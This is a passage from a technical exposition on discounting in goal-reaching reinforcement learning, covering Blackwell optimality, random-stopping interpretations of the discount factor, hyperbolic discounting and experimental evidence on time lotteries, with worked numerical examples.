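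### When time has no value

The undiscounted agent's indifference to time is defensible when only the outcome matters. A chess tournament awards one point for a win, whether it takes 40 moves or 200, so a program that reliably wins in 200 moves scores as well as one that reliably wins in 40. Discounting could even make the program worse, by leading it to choose a quicker but less certain win. The same argument applies to the maze robot if nobody minds how long it takes. On this view, a designer who is unhappy with a slow agent wanted speed but left it out of the objective.

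The defence assumes that delay doesn't affect the chance of success, but it often does. A program that plays on in a won position has more chances to make a mistake. If each move had a one in a thousand chance of throwing away the win, a hundred extra moves would throw it away about 9.5% of the time. The fifty-move rule also limits how long the program can delay. In the two rooms, a robot that takes the exit with probability 0.01 at each step will eventually leave. But if its battery lasts for only 100 steps, in 37% of runs it will still be inside when the power runs out.

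An undiscounted agent can account for these risks if its model includes them. With the battery included, the slow policy's success probability is 0.63 instead of 1, so leaving immediately is better. The agent still has no reason to prefer leaving at step 1 to leaving at step 99, since both are within the limit (a later section discusses deadlines). Likewise, raising the reactor's rods again can lower the probability of a safe shutdown, but the agent accounts for this only if its model includes the heat that builds up during the delay.

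Other drawbacks of delay do not affect the chance of success. A chess program uses more computing time to win in 200 moves than in 40, and a slow delivery robot keeps its customer waiting even if it always arrives. A more detailed model of the environment will not make a MAXPROB agent avoid these drawbacks, because its objective includes only the probability of reaching the goal.

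## Discount factors close enough to one

A slight discount makes the agent prefer to reach the goal sooner, a preference it lacks at γ = 1. If γ is close enough to one, this preference doesn't lower the agent's probability of reaching the goal. How close γ has to be depends on the problem.

### Why success comes first

Write ε for 1 − γ. A success after T steps is worth (1 − ε)^T, which is about 1 − εT when εT is small. Averaging over the successful runs and multiplying by the success probability p gives

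V_γ ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ) × L)

where L is the mean delay of the successful runs. For a run of T steps, the error in this approximation is at most ½T(T − 1)ε².

The robot's corridor has p = 0.96 and L = 5. At γ = 0.99 the approximation gives 0.912, and the exact payoff is 0.913. At γ = 0.9 it gives 0.48 instead of 0.573, because (1 − γ) × L is then 0.5, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

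For two policies, the difference in payoff is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) − (1 − γ) × (p₁L₁ − p₂L₂)

As γ approaches one, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays fixed. Once γ is close enough to one, the policy with the higher success probability is therefore preferred, however small the difference and however long that policy takes. If the success probabilities are equal, the first term is zero and the policy with the shorter mean delay is preferred. If the mean delays are also equal, the preference depends on the next term of the expansion, which is larger for the policy whose arrival times are more spread out.

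### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some point up to, but not including, one. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out a standard proof:

1. The values of a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
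2. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio. Either it is zero everywhere or it is zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many policies to compare, since policies that always take the same action in the same state are enough. So there is a last value of γ, below one, at which any two policies change places.
4. Above that value the ranking is fixed, and a policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way up to one.

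The robot's two routes change places once, at 30/31, and the two ways of playing the gambler's game change places at about 0.948. Below the last switch, though, the ranking can be less orderly than these examples suggest. Take two routes to a goal:

- **Steady:** succeeds with probability 0.80, always in 2 steps.
- **Uneven:** arrives in 1 step with probability 0.40, in 10 steps with probability 0.55, and otherwise fails.

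| γ | Steady: 0.80γ² | Uneven: 0.40γ + 0.55γ^10 | Success probability of the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.379 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.784 | 0.893 | 0.95 |

The agent's preferred route switches when γ reaches about 0.501 and switches back at about 0.955. A very impatient agent takes the uneven route because it might arrive in one step, and a very patient agent takes it because that route fails less often. Between the two values, the agent takes the other route, so raising γ past 0.501 makes it less reliable. A designer who raises γ a little and sees the success rate fall has therefore not necessarily made an error. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that when there are rewards and losses along the way, the ranking of two policies can switch any number of times.

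Grand-Clément and Petrik also define the Blackwell discount factor, the smallest value above which the discounted optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. It can be larger than the discount factor from which a given Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 1 at once or choose between two other courses of action, worth 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². Taking the 1 is optimal from γ = ½ upwards. But at γ = ¾ the second of these courses is also worth 1, so a program that solves the problem there may return a policy that is worse at every other γ above ½. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore ¾. They say earlier work often overlooked the distinction between these two thresholds, and they cite Dewanto and Gallagher as an example.

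A designer who knew this factor could pick any γ above it and use an ordinary algorithm for discounted problems. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit for the factor from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. They use a theorem on how close together two roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can lie. The limit is loose because it holds for every finite problem. For the robot, with eight states and probabilities in fiftieths, the limit is about 1 − 10^−535, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round to one, while the factor itself is 0.968.

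### The theorem for goal-only problems

Ayoub and colleagues apply Blackwell's idea to the case where only success is rewarded. They assume a limit of H steps on every run, finitely many states and actions, and a reward of 1 if the run ends in a goal state and 0 otherwise. They also consider only a given class of policies, because a language model with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every policy.

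They prove that every Blackwell optimal policy in the class has the highest success probability in the class and, among the policies with that probability, the shortest mean delay. The proof uses the expansion above. Because no run lasts longer than H steps, a single error bound proportional to ε² holds for all policies. If another policy in the class had a higher success probability than a Blackwell optimal policy, then for γ close enough to one, the difference in p would outweigh both the delay term and the error. The other policy would then have the higher payoff, which contradicts optimality. If it had the same success probability but a shorter mean delay, the delay term would outweigh the error, again contradicting optimality.

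The converse is not always true. Suppose two models both answer two equally common questions correctly. One uses three tokens on each question, and the other uses one token on the first and five on the second. They have the same accuracy and mean length, but only the second can be Blackwell optimal, because the average of γ and γ⁵ is greater than γ³. A corollary in the paper's appendix states that the most accurate policies of shortest mean length are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones, but it needs the extra condition that no such ties occur.

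Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy exists if the class of policies is finite, and this assumption does real work. Imagine an agent that can carry out two checks on its way to a goal two steps away. Each check takes one step, and the run fails only if the agent skips both. A single setting x gives the probability of skipping each check. The payoff is

γ⁴(1 − x)² + 2γ³x(1 − x)

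which is highest at x = (1 − γ) / (2 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the best x is about 0.0099, and the agent fails in about one run in 10,000. At every γ below one the best x is above zero, and it changes with γ, so no policy in this infinite class is Blackwell optimal. The loss is small here, but the agent never quite puts success first.

Language models in training sample their tokens with probabilities that vary continuously, so their policies also form an infinite class. Ayoub and colleagues therefore consider the deployed model, which always emits the most probable token. With finitely many tokens and a length limit, there are finitely many such policies. In the example, an agent that always took the more probable action at x = 0.0099 would carry out both checks and never fail. The theorem describes the best deployed policy but does not guarantee that training will find it.

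The paper concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and length, up to a point that depends on the problem and the model. This claim is narrow, because above the Blackwell discount factor the agent saves only those steps that add nothing to its chance of success. It will still take a thousand steps to raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point if the most reliable policy requires them.

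### No factor is close enough for every problem

Ayoub and colleagues point out that for a finite list of problems, the largest Blackwell discount factor is below one, and any γ above it works for the whole list. But adding a problem can raise that maximum, and no value below one works for all possible problems.

With fixed delays, γ has to exceed the switching point (p_fast / p_safe)^(1/k), where k is the number of extra steps on the safe route:

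| Success probability, fast and safe | Extra steps | γ must exceed about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 15 | 0.9886 |
| 0.99 and 1 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 and 1 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |
| 0.50 and 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999993 |

For an agent to prefer a slower but more reliable route to the goal, 1 − γ must be below roughly the relative gain in success probability divided by the number of extra steps. This bound can be very small because the gain is tiny or because the delay is long. When the delay is long, an agent whose γ is too low can give up a large gain in success probability. At γ = 0.999999, a reward loses half its value in about 693,000 steps, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of success to certain success 700,000 steps later.

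Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove two theorems about discount factors close to one. The theorems cover problems in which every action has a cost, the agent minimises its total discounted cost, and costs continue forever in a dead end. Theorem 4 compares two policies, assuming that the goal carries a reward. If one policy has a higher success probability, it also has the lower discounted cost once γ is close enough to one. If both policies always succeed, the same is true of the one with the lower expected cost.

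The goal reward required by the proof depends on γ and grows as γ approaches one. With a fixed reward, the first part may not hold. Suppose one policy fails in 10% of runs, reaching a dead end that costs 10 per step, while another fails in 20% of runs, reaching a dead end that costs 1 per step. The expected costs of failure are then about 1/(1 − γ) and 0.2/(1 − γ). As γ approaches one, the gap between them outgrows any fixed reward, and the less reliable policy has the lower discounted cost.

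Theorem 5 is the impossibility result. For any γ below one, there is a problem in which the more reliable policy has the higher discounted cost. The counterexample needs one decision:

- **Action a** leads to the goal with certainty and costs c_a.
- **Action b** costs c_b and leads to the goal with probability P. Otherwise it leads to a dead end, where the agent pays c_b at every later step.

The discounted cost of a is c_a, and that of b is c_b + (1 − P) × c_b × γ / (1 − γ). With c_b = 1, P = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, action b costs 10.9, so the agent prefers b if a costs 11. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the cost of b to 100.9, which corrects this choice, but the same problem returns if a costs 101. Both actions take a single step, so the high cost of a has the same effect here as a long delay in a goal-only problem.

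Freire and Delgado conclude that γ cannot be set once for all problems, and they propose a criterion that a later section describes. Their experiments also show that falling short of the highest success probability can be harmless. In their river problem, an agent has to cross above a waterfall, either by swimming or by walking to a distant bridge that is always safe. They tried discount factors up to 0.999999999, and the bridge was the best choice only with the strongest of three currents. With the weaker currents, the agent could walk part of the way to the bridge, then swim, and still succeed with a probability very near one.

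### When the environment is unknown

To calculate the necessary γ, a designer has to know how far apart the success probabilities are and how long each policy takes. A learning agent starts without this information. If two policies succeed in about 90% of runs and their success probabilities differ by 0.001, each policy needs about 720,000 runs before the measured gap is twice its standard error. No finite number of runs can rule out an even smaller gap.

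A designer who is content with nearly the best success probability needs to know less. Let p* be the highest success probability and L* the mean delay of a policy that attains it. The success probability of the discounted optimal policy is at least its own payoff, which is at least the payoff of the most reliable policy, which is at least p* × (1 − (1 − γ)L*). The agent therefore gives up at most

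(1 − γ) × p* × L*

in success probability. If the most reliable policy takes 1,000 steps on average, γ = 0.99999 limits the loss to one percentage point, whatever the gaps between the policies are. The designer still has to have an upper limit for L*, and an unknown environment does not supply one.

Suppose a machine has two levers and the agent must commit to one of them. With the first lever, the goal arrives at each step with probability q, and with the second it never arrives. Given unlimited time, the first lever succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. If q is one in a billion, an agent that practises for a million steps has at most a 0.1% chance of seeing a single success. It can do little better than guess, and half its guesses will pick the lever that never reaches the goal. More practice doesn't remove the difficulty, because for any amount of practice, some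 q is too small to detect.

Yang, Littman and Carbin prove a general result of this kind in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). Their goals are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about whole runs, such as "eventually reach the street" or "never enter the storeroom". They call a goal learnable if some algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of interactions with any environment. They show that a goal is learnable only if a finite stretch of the run is always enough to tell whether it has been met. "Reach the street within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the street" does not, because a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still do so.

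Discounting makes the lever problem learnable by making the choice of the wrong lever matter little. At γ = 0.99, the right lever has a discounted payoff of about one ten-millionth, so an agent that picks the wrong one is nearly optimal by the discounted measure, even though its probability of success is 0 instead of 1.

### Discounting visits instead of time

Some goals in temporal logic never end. For example, a patrol robot may have to go back and forth between two rooms forever while avoiding a third. Researchers translate the formula for such a goal into an automaton, a machine that tracks a run's progress. Some of the automaton's states are accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

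Giving an agent a reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state, and discounting as usual, can favor an action that is less likely to satisfy the goal. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example. Action A leads with certainty to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step, and is worth 1/(1 − γ²). Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to permanent failure, so it is worth α/(1 − γ). Action A always satisfies the goal, but B is worth more whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ).

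The paper's claim that B is better for every γ if α is above ½ is too strong. By its own formulas, the agent prefers A when α = 0.6 and γ is below ⅔. The paper is still correct that no ordinary discount factor is safe, since for any γ above zero some α below one makes B the better choice. The failure is also worse than in a goal-only problem, because bringing γ closer to one does not fix it. When γ is near one, the agent in effect maximises its average reward per step, which is ½ for A and α for B. The Blackwell optimal policy therefore takes the risk for any α above ½.

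Voloshin and colleagues therefore propose "eventual discounting", in which the reward is multiplied by γ after each accepting visit but not after the steps between visits. Every run that satisfies the goal then earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), no matter how far apart the visits are. A failed run with k accepting visits earns (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). When these totals are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the scale of a probability, A is worth 1 and B is worth α, so the agent chooses A.

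Failed runs that visit accepting states before they fail still earn something, so the guarantee is approximate. The chosen policy's probability of satisfying the goal falls short of the best possible by at most

2 × ln(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits in failed runs that any policy can produce. If O is 3, the shortfall is at most 0.06 at γ = 0.99 and 0.006 at γ = 0.999.

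The number of visits now matters in the way that delay did before, and again no single γ is safe. At γ = 0.99, a patrol that always breaks down after 300 accepting visits has a scaled payoff of 1 − 0.99^300, or 0.951. The agent prefers it to a patrol that continues forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails at once, even though the first patrol never satisfies the goal.

When the task is only to reach a goal once, failed runs contain no accepting visits, so the scaled payoff equals the success probability exactly. Under eventual discounting, the agent then behaves like the undiscounted one and has no preference for reaching the goal sooner. The guarantee also concerns the best policy under the new objective, and the theorem about unlearnable goals still applies to any attempt to find that policy by trial and error.

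### The price of a factor near one

If only the final policy mattered, a γ of 0.999999999 would be close enough to one for most practical problems. But Dewanto and Gallagher collect theoretical and experimental results in which learning slows as γ rises, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). When each round of updates multiplies the largest error by γ, as with a wrong guess for the robot's storeroom, reducing the error to a thousandth of its size takes about 690 rounds at γ = 0.99, 6,900 at 0.999 and 6.9 million at 0.999999.

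In a test on a small navigation task, the critical discount factor was about 0.83. Higher values made the program converge more slowly, and lower values led it to worse policies. The critical value also changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among environments of the same type, so a designer cannot assume that the value for one task will suit another.

Noise is also a problem when γ is close to one. In problems with a reward at every step, a higher γ makes estimates more variable because each one includes more of the distant future. A goal-only payoff always lies between 0 and 1, which limits this effect, but as γ rises, the advantage of a faster route shrinks and the randomness of success and failure does not. Suppose two policies both succeed in 90% of runs, one in 5 steps and the other in 6. An experimenter needs about 8,800 runs of each policy at γ = 0.99,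 and about 888,000 at γ = 0.999, for the difference between their average payoffs to be twice its standard error. The experimenter could see the difference at once by comparing the delays directly, but a program that learns only from the discounted reward has to estimate it from the noisy payoffs.

Rounding has a similar effect. Dewanto and Gallagher note that when γ is extremely close to one, limited-precision calculations can lose the small terms that separate otherwise equal policies. The program then returns a policy that is optimal without discounting but may be slow. They recommend a γ above the critical value but clearly below one.

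When rewards are rare, a 2008 result by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer favours setting γ below the critical value. A lower γ makes the objective less accurate, but it can more than compensate by reducing the error in the estimated values. The program then learns a better policy than it would have from the right objective.

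## Random stopping and uncertain arrival times

A discount factor can also represent a risk of interruption. Suppose that at each step, independently of what the agent does, the run has probability 1 − γ of being stopped and counted as a failure. An agent that faces this risk and cares only about reaching the goal has the same expected payoffs as a discounting agent that doesn't face it.

### The chance of beating the clock

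The proof is short:

1. Take a run that would reach the goal after T steps if nothing interrupted it. It beats the clock only if the clock lets all T steps go ahead.
2. The clock allows each step with chance γ, independently of the others, so the run beats it with probability γ^T.
3. A run that would never reach the goal fails whatever the clock does.
4. Averaging over all runs, the probability of reaching the goal before the clock stops the run is E[γ^T × 1{success}], which is V_γ.

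At γ = 0.9, the clock has a one in ten chance of stopping the robot at each step. Out of 1,000 runs on the stairs, on average, the clock stops 263, the robot breaks apart in 81, and it reaches the street in 656. This success rate matches the discounted payoff of the stairs, 0.656.

A random clock gives the same average score as discounting, but the scores of individual runs differ. Every run scores 0 or 1 with the clock, while each success scores γ^T under discounting. The clock therefore adds noise, so a program that estimates payoffs from experience needs fewer runs if it multiplies by γ^T than if it simulates the clock.

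*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) describes the same equivalence for problems with costs. Any discounted problem becomes an undiscounted one if every action has an extra chance 1 − γ of ending the run. This extra chance alone would end the run after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 at γ = 0.99. Under every policy, the run ends with probability 1, which is why discounting got rid of the endless loops in the two-room building.

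In Hansen's version, the clock sends the agent to a terminal state where it receives no further penalties. With a goal reward, the clock has to lead to a separate failure state, since otherwise the agent would collect the reward for being interrupted. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal therefore tries to get there before the clock stops it, while an agent penalized at each step can escape further penalties by waiting for the clock. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it spends circling a room, and could leave at once for a penalty of 12. At γ = 0.9, circling forever has a total discounted penalty of 10, so the robot stays. This choice makes sense if a clock will end the penalties after ten steps on average, but without a clock the undiscounted total grows without limit.

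Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, built random stopping into a game between two players with opposed interests. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. At every step, whatever the players choose, the game has some chance of ending. It therefore ends with probability 1, and the expected payoffs are finite, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* explains. A set of lecture notes on the model, *Lecture 1*, gives the bound. If the chance of stopping is always at least s and no single payoff is larger than M, the expected total is at most

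M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

Setting s = 1 − γ gives the usual bound on a discounted total, M/(1 − γ). *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later covered games that never end, where this bound does not apply.

The clock is also a special case of a broader problem, reaching a target before some disaster. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) gives the examples of an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision and an investor who must reach a level of wealth without falling below a minimum. The paper assigns a value of 1 to states in the target and 0 to states outside the safe region. The value of any other state is the expected value of the next state under the best action. Under some technical conditions, the paper proves that the highest achievable success probabilities satisfy this equation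 and that a policy can attain them by always taking the same action in the same state. One condition is that every policy eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe region. The clock guarantees this if interruption counts as leaving the safe region.

### When nothing stops the run

Discounting can represent a real risk that the task will end early, for example because a motor burns out or a customer cancels an order. If this risk is the same at every step and the agent can't influence it, V_γ is the agent's true success probability when γ is the chance of continuing past each step. The stairs are therefore the more reliable route for a robot with a 10% risk of breaking down at each step.

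If nothing interrupts the robot, a γ of 0.9 makes it accept a higher risk of failure in order to finish before an interruption that never comes. Hansen considers discounting poorly motivated for many planning problems in AI, partly because it can change which policy is optimal.

A designer can also count the risk of interruption twice. Suppose the fast route succeeds with probability 0.80 after 5 steps, the safe route succeeds with probability 0.95 after 20 steps, and each step carries a real 1% risk of interruption. The safe route is then only slightly more reliable than the fast one. If the designer trains the agent in a simulator that already interrupts runs at this rate and also sets γ = 0.99, the combined factor is 0.99², or about 0.980. This is below the switching point of 0.9886, so the agent learns to take the fast route and succeeds less often than it could.

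### Risks that depend on the state or action

Real risks are rarely the same everywhere. If γ₁ is the chance of surviving the first step, γ₂ the second, and so on, the success probability becomes

E[γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_T × 1{success}]

The number of steps no longer determines the discount. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.1% each leave the agent a 98.0% chance of survival, while a single step with a risk of 3% leaves 97%. An agent facing these risks would take the twenty-step route to avoid the single dangerous step.

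The agent may even gain by delaying if its actions affect the risk. Suppose a robot has a 20-step route that is sure to reach the goal unless the robot breaks down, which has a 2% risk of happening at each step. If it sets off at once, it arrives with probability 0.668. It could instead spend three steps on repairs, at the same 2% risk, and reduce the risk on the route to 0.5% per step. It would then arrive with probability 0.98³ × 0.995²⁰, or 0.851. With a constant γ below one, the repairs would only delay the reward and so lower the payoff.

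Shapley's games allow the stopping chance to vary with the state and the players' moves. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar form of discounting from seven axioms about rational preferences. The first four are standard axioms of expected utility. The other three concern plans:

- If two plans lead to the same behaviour from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
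- The agent ranks plans for the next step onwards in the same way just before and just after it acts.
- Following a plan for n steps and then doing something else becomes as good as following the plan forever as n grows.

From these axioms, Pitis proves that the value of taking action a in state s has the form

R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected value of what follows)

Here R is a reward and Γ is a positive factor that can differ for every state and action. Γ can exceed one in places, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run. A survival probability cannot exceed one, so the axioms permit preferences that a random stopping time cannot represent. Earlier derivations by Meyer and by Epstein kept the factor at or below one because they considered sequences that repeat the same step forever, whose value would grow without limit if the factor were above one. Pitis replies that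 an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which the same pawn makes the same move every turn.

A designer who wants a constant γ can often compensate by changing the rewards. Pitis proves that for any 0 ≤ γ < 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the right values to the optimal policy and to any single action followed by optimal behaviour. Other policies may still get the wrong values. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. The utilities that Pitis assigns to the possible walks satisfy the axioms, but rewards fitted with γ = 0.9 give two of the walks values of −30 and −20, which are wrong and in the wrong order. A designer who compares imperfect policies using these rewards could therefore choose the worse one.

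### An unknown stopping chance

The agent may know that a clock exists without knowing how fast it runs. Suppose the clock has a constant rate h, so that the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−ht). This is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−h). If the agent's beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its overall chance of surviving t steps is the average

∫₀^∞ e^(−ht) × (1/k) × e^(−h/k) dh = 1/(1 + kt)

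Economists call this kind of weight hyperbolic. It falls about as fast as ordinary discounting at the mean rate k at first, then much more slowly. With k = 0.05, the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 over the first 20 steps and takes another 40 to halve again.

The agent's preference between the fast and safe routes now depends on when they start:

| Start | Fast: p = 0.80, 5 steps | Safe: p = 0.95, 20 steps | Better route |
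|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.80/1.25 = 0.640 | 0.95/2 = 0.475 | fast |
| After 100 steps | 0.80/6.25 = 0.128 | 0.95/7 = 0.136 | safe |

The preference switches when the delay before both routes reaches 55 steps. With a constant γ, a shared delay would cancel out. Here it matters because the agent takes either route only if it survives the delay, which is more likely if the clock is slow. With a slow clock, the safe route's extra 15 steps add little risk.

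This reversal doesn't make the agent inconsistent. Suppose it plans to take the safe route after 100 steps and is still running when the time comes. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probabilities after an observation, its beliefs about h are again exponential, but with mean

k / (1 + 100k) = 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083

The fast route is now worth 0.768 and the safe route 0.814. Each value is six times what it was in the original plan, because the agent had a one-in-six chance of surviving the wait. Dividing both values by the same survival probability does not change which is larger, so the agent keeps to its plan.

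An agent that reset k to 0.05 at every step would change its mind. After 100 steps, it would ignore the evidence from its survival so far, value the routes at 0.640 and 0.475 again, and take the fast one. Its true chance of success would then be 0.768 instead of 0.814.

The formula 1/(1 + kt) requires an exponential prior over the stopping rate, but patience also grows under other priors. As long as the agent is unsure of a constant stopping rate, each step it survives is evidence for a lower rate. If the agent knew that the rate was either 0.01 or 0.10, for instance, its patience would rise towards that of an agent certain of 0.01.

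The best action can therefore depend on how long the run has lasted as well as on the current state. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, accept constant discounting as a good model of a termination probability, but want other weights for tasks where the agent should pass up an early reward for a better one later. They point out that the best policy generally changes over time with such weights. One of their algorithms plans a separate policy for each of the first H steps and then uses an ordinary discounted policy. Another searches for a single policy that ignores elapsed time, but it loses the usual guarantee that each update improves the policy and can get stuck cycling among poor policies.

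### Why uncertain arrival times raise the payoff

Discounting also affects how an agent chooses between a predictable delay and an unpredictable one. In the table, γ is 0.9 and each pair of outcomes is equally likely:

| Arrival | Average delay | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps for certain | 10 | 0.349 |
| 1 or 19 steps | 10 | 0.518 |
| 1 or 39 steps | 20 | 0.458 |
| 1 step or never | infinite | 0.450 |

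With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the agent prefers an even chance of arriving in 1 or 39 steps to arriving in exactly 10, although the average delay is twice as long. It would still prefer the gamble if the 39-step outcome were replaced by never arriving, because the 50% chance of arriving in 1 step contributes 0.45 to the expected discounted reward, while arriving in exactly 10 steps is worth about 0.35.

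These preferences follow from the shape of γ^T, which is convex: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Replace a certain arrival at step T with an even chance of arriving one step earlier or one step later. The payoff changes by

½γ^(T−1) + ½γ^(T+1) − γ^T = ½γ^(T−1) × (1 − γ)²

This is positive for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent gains from the uncertainty. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, the average of γ^T is at least γ raised to the average delay for any distribution of the arrival time T. In effect, the agent has an exponential utility over delay, which a later section covers as a criterion in its own right.

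If runs really do stop at random, a preference for uncertain arrival times is a preference for a higher chance of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, 55% of all runs stop between steps 1 and 10, but only 21% stop between steps 10 and 19, because fewer runs are left to stop. Moving one arrival from step 10 to step 1 therefore raises the chance of success more than moving another from step 10 to step 19 lowers it.

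If nothing can end the process early, all arrivals at finite times succeed equally often, and the agent's choice of an uncertain arrival time only makes its timing less predictable. A customer waiting at home for a delivery would probably prefer a predictable time. So would anyone with a deadline. If the parcel is useless after step 12, arriving at step 10 always succeeds, while an equal chance of arriving after 1 or 19 steps succeeds half the time. Raising γ weakens the agent's preference for the uncertain arrival but doesn't reverse it. At γ = 0.99, the payoff is 0.908 for the uncertain arrival and 0.904 for the certain one.

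### Time lotteries

Economists call a fixed prize with a random payment date a time lottery. Discounting implies a preference for uncertain dates, but *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the subjects in its experiment made choices that violated this preference.

*Time Lotteries*, the 2014 working-paper version of the study by DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (revised in 2018), describes an experiment with 197 subjects at a laboratory of the Wharton business school. Each subject answered five questions, choosing between two options that offered the same prize at the same average date, but with the possible payment dates more spread out in one option than in the other. One question offered a choice between $15 in two weeks and a lottery that paid $15 in one week with probability 0.75 or in five weeks with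 probability 0.25. Other questions measured the subjects' patience and their attitudes to ordinary risks with money. At the end, the experimenters picked one question at random and paid the subject according to the answer. Payments could take up to 12 weeks in one version of the experiment and up to 5 weeks in the other.

| | Long delays | Short delays |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the less uncertain date in the first question | 65.7% | 56.0% |
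| Less uncertain choices, all five questions | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| Subjects who made at least three such choices | 65% | 49% |
| Subjects who made none | 2.9% | 9.9% |

The claim about almost all subjects comes from the bottom row, where a single choice of the less uncertain date counts as a violation. This is weak evidence of a consistent dislike of uncertainty, because a subject who tossed a coin for each of the five questions would have had a 97% chance of making at least one such choice. With short delays, choices overall were split almost evenly.

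The results for long delays are more convincing. Nearly two-thirds of the subjects who faced them chose the certain date in the first question, before any other question could influence them. Discounting also predicts that longer delays make the uncertain option more attractive, but they made it less attractive to the subjects. However, with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the uncertain option in the $15 question is worth only about a fifth of a cent more than the certain one, so a slight dislike of not knowing when the money will come would outweigh that difference.

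Other studies that DeJarnette and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one survey without real payments, about a third of business owners preferred certain dates to uncertain ones, and in another, most people did. Animals searching for food tended to prefer uncertain delays.

Changing the shape of the discount function does not help much. The *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020) proves that an agent which multiplies the value of a prize by a weight D(t) always prefers uncertain dates if and only if D is convex. Hyperbolic weights are convex too. Over an endless horizon, no such agent can always prefer certain dates, because its weight would have to fall by at least as much at each step as at the one before, and would eventually drop below zero. In the experiment, 82% of subjects had convex discounting by a separate measure, yet they chose certain dates about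 as often as the whole group.

The supplement also states that such an agent can prefer a certain date to an even chance of one period earlier or later in only finitely many periods, which is too strong. If the weight starts at 1 and falls by 0.1, 0.2, 0.01, 0.02, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, it never falls below 0.66, and the agent prefers the certain date wherever a small drop comes before a larger one, which happens infinitely often. The supplement's proof shows only that the strength of any such preference approaches zero as the dates become more distant.

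To allow for a general dislike of uncertain dates, DeJarnette and colleagues apply an increasing function φ to the discounted value before averaging:

E[φ(γ^t × u(x))]

where u(x) is the value of receiving prize x immediately. If φ is the logarithm, only the average date matters, because the logarithm of γ^t is t × ln γ. If φ is more concave than the logarithm, meaning that it bends downwards more sharply, the agent prefers certain dates.

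This model conflicts with another plausible preference, which DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone is paid next week or in ten weeks, with $20 on one date and $10 on the other. A stochastically impatient person wants the $20 on the earlier date. But that choice risks the worst outcome, $10 in ten weeks, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent will sometimes put the $20 on the later date to avoid it. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of models, an agent who even once prefers a known date to an uncertain one with the same average must violate stochastic impatience somewhere. They can keep stochastic impatience only by changing how the agent treats risks spread over several periods. Three of the four published another paper in 2025 on stochastic impatience and the separation of attitudes to time and risk.

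The model with φ also has a problem when the agent may fail. In the model, prizes always arrive and have positive value, whereas a failed run is worth zero. If φ is the logarithm or a more concave function, φ(0) is minus infinity. The agent would then rate every policy with any chance of failure as infinitely bad, so it could not distinguish a policy that fails in 1% of runs from one that fails in 99%.

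## Step costs, failure penalties and rewards along the way

So far, the only reward has been for reaching the goal. Designers often add a cost for each step, a penalty for failure or small rewards for progress, and these additions can change which policy is best.

### Charging for steps instead of paying for success

A designer who wants a fast robot can leave out the goal reward and subtract a fixed step cost until the robot arrives. Suppose the step cost is 1 − γ and the agent discounts it like any other reward. A successful run of T steps then scores

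−(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = γ^T − 1

With a discounted goal reward, the same run would score γ^T. A robot stuck in a dead end incurs the step cost forever and scores −1, where the goal reward would have given it 0. Every run therefore scores exactly 1 less with step costs than with the goal reward. Each policy's average score also drops by 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

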